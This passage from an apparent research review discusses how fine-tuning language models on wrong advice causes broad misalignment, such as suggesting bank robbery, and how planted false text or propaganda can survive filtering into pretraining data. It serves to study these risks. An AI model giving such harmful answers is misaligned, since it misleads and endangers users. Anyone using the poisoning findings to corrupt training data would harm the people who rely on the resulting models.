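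Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because models trained on absurd advice more often gave absurd answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent and replaced.

Some of this apparent spread may be ordinary bad advice within the training field. Ten of the 44 questions were about health, so a model trained on bad health advice would probably answer them badly. For this reason, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts only answers outside the training field. But this overlap can't explain the bank robbery, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found similar effects in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Harmful answers were most common on questions about safety, but they also appeared on questions about everyday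 relationships.

Mixing in ordinary material greatly reduces the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used Turner and colleagues' three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, but made half of each training set ordinary chat. Only one of six models showed significant misalignment outside the field, in 18% of its answers. Many developers of specialist models also include general material, so their models may be less prone to this problem than those in Wang and colleagues' main experiments.

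These studies show that a developer who tests a specialist model only within its field could miss serious faults elsewhere. They don't show whether readers would notice the faults, because language models graded the answers. Most people would recognise advice to rob a bank as bad, and might then distrust everything else the model wrote. They would be much less likely to notice the subtly wrong health advice that the model was trained on.

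### Why planted errors can't show how common accidental ones are

The number of errors in these experiments depends on how many the researchers chose to plant. The experiments estimate how much harm false text does once a model has learned from it, but the risk in practice also depends on how much false text gets into real training sets.

Developers filter their training data, which removes some false text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, criticise earlier studies for ignoring this step. They developed a way to estimate how much planted text survives filtering, and concluded that text posted in public online discussions can still end up in training data.

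Planted errors are also more consistent than most accidental ones. Tian and Rizoiu's main experiment used 1,000 consistent statements for each false capital, whereas a careless author's mistake might appear once among many documents that give the correct fact. But some accidental errors recur, such as "basilar" for "basal", which Google blamed for Med-Gemini's mistake. These might affect a model much as planted ones do. Wang and colleagues found that training on human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent, but they measured malicious answers, which are a poor guide to factual errors.

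In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) asked how much incorrect data a specialist training set can contain before the model's performance drops. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on financial, health, legal and programming examples, of which 10% to 90% were correct. They write in the abstract that 10–25% incorrect data severely reduces performance in the specialist field, but in the results section they call the effect insignificant. Their baseline was GPT-4o before fine-tuning, and they did not train a model on entirely correct examples, so fine-tuning itself could have caused some of any decline.

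Measuring the rate of accidental errors would require a different kind of study, in which experts check a random sample of factual claims from an ordinary specialist model and its base model.
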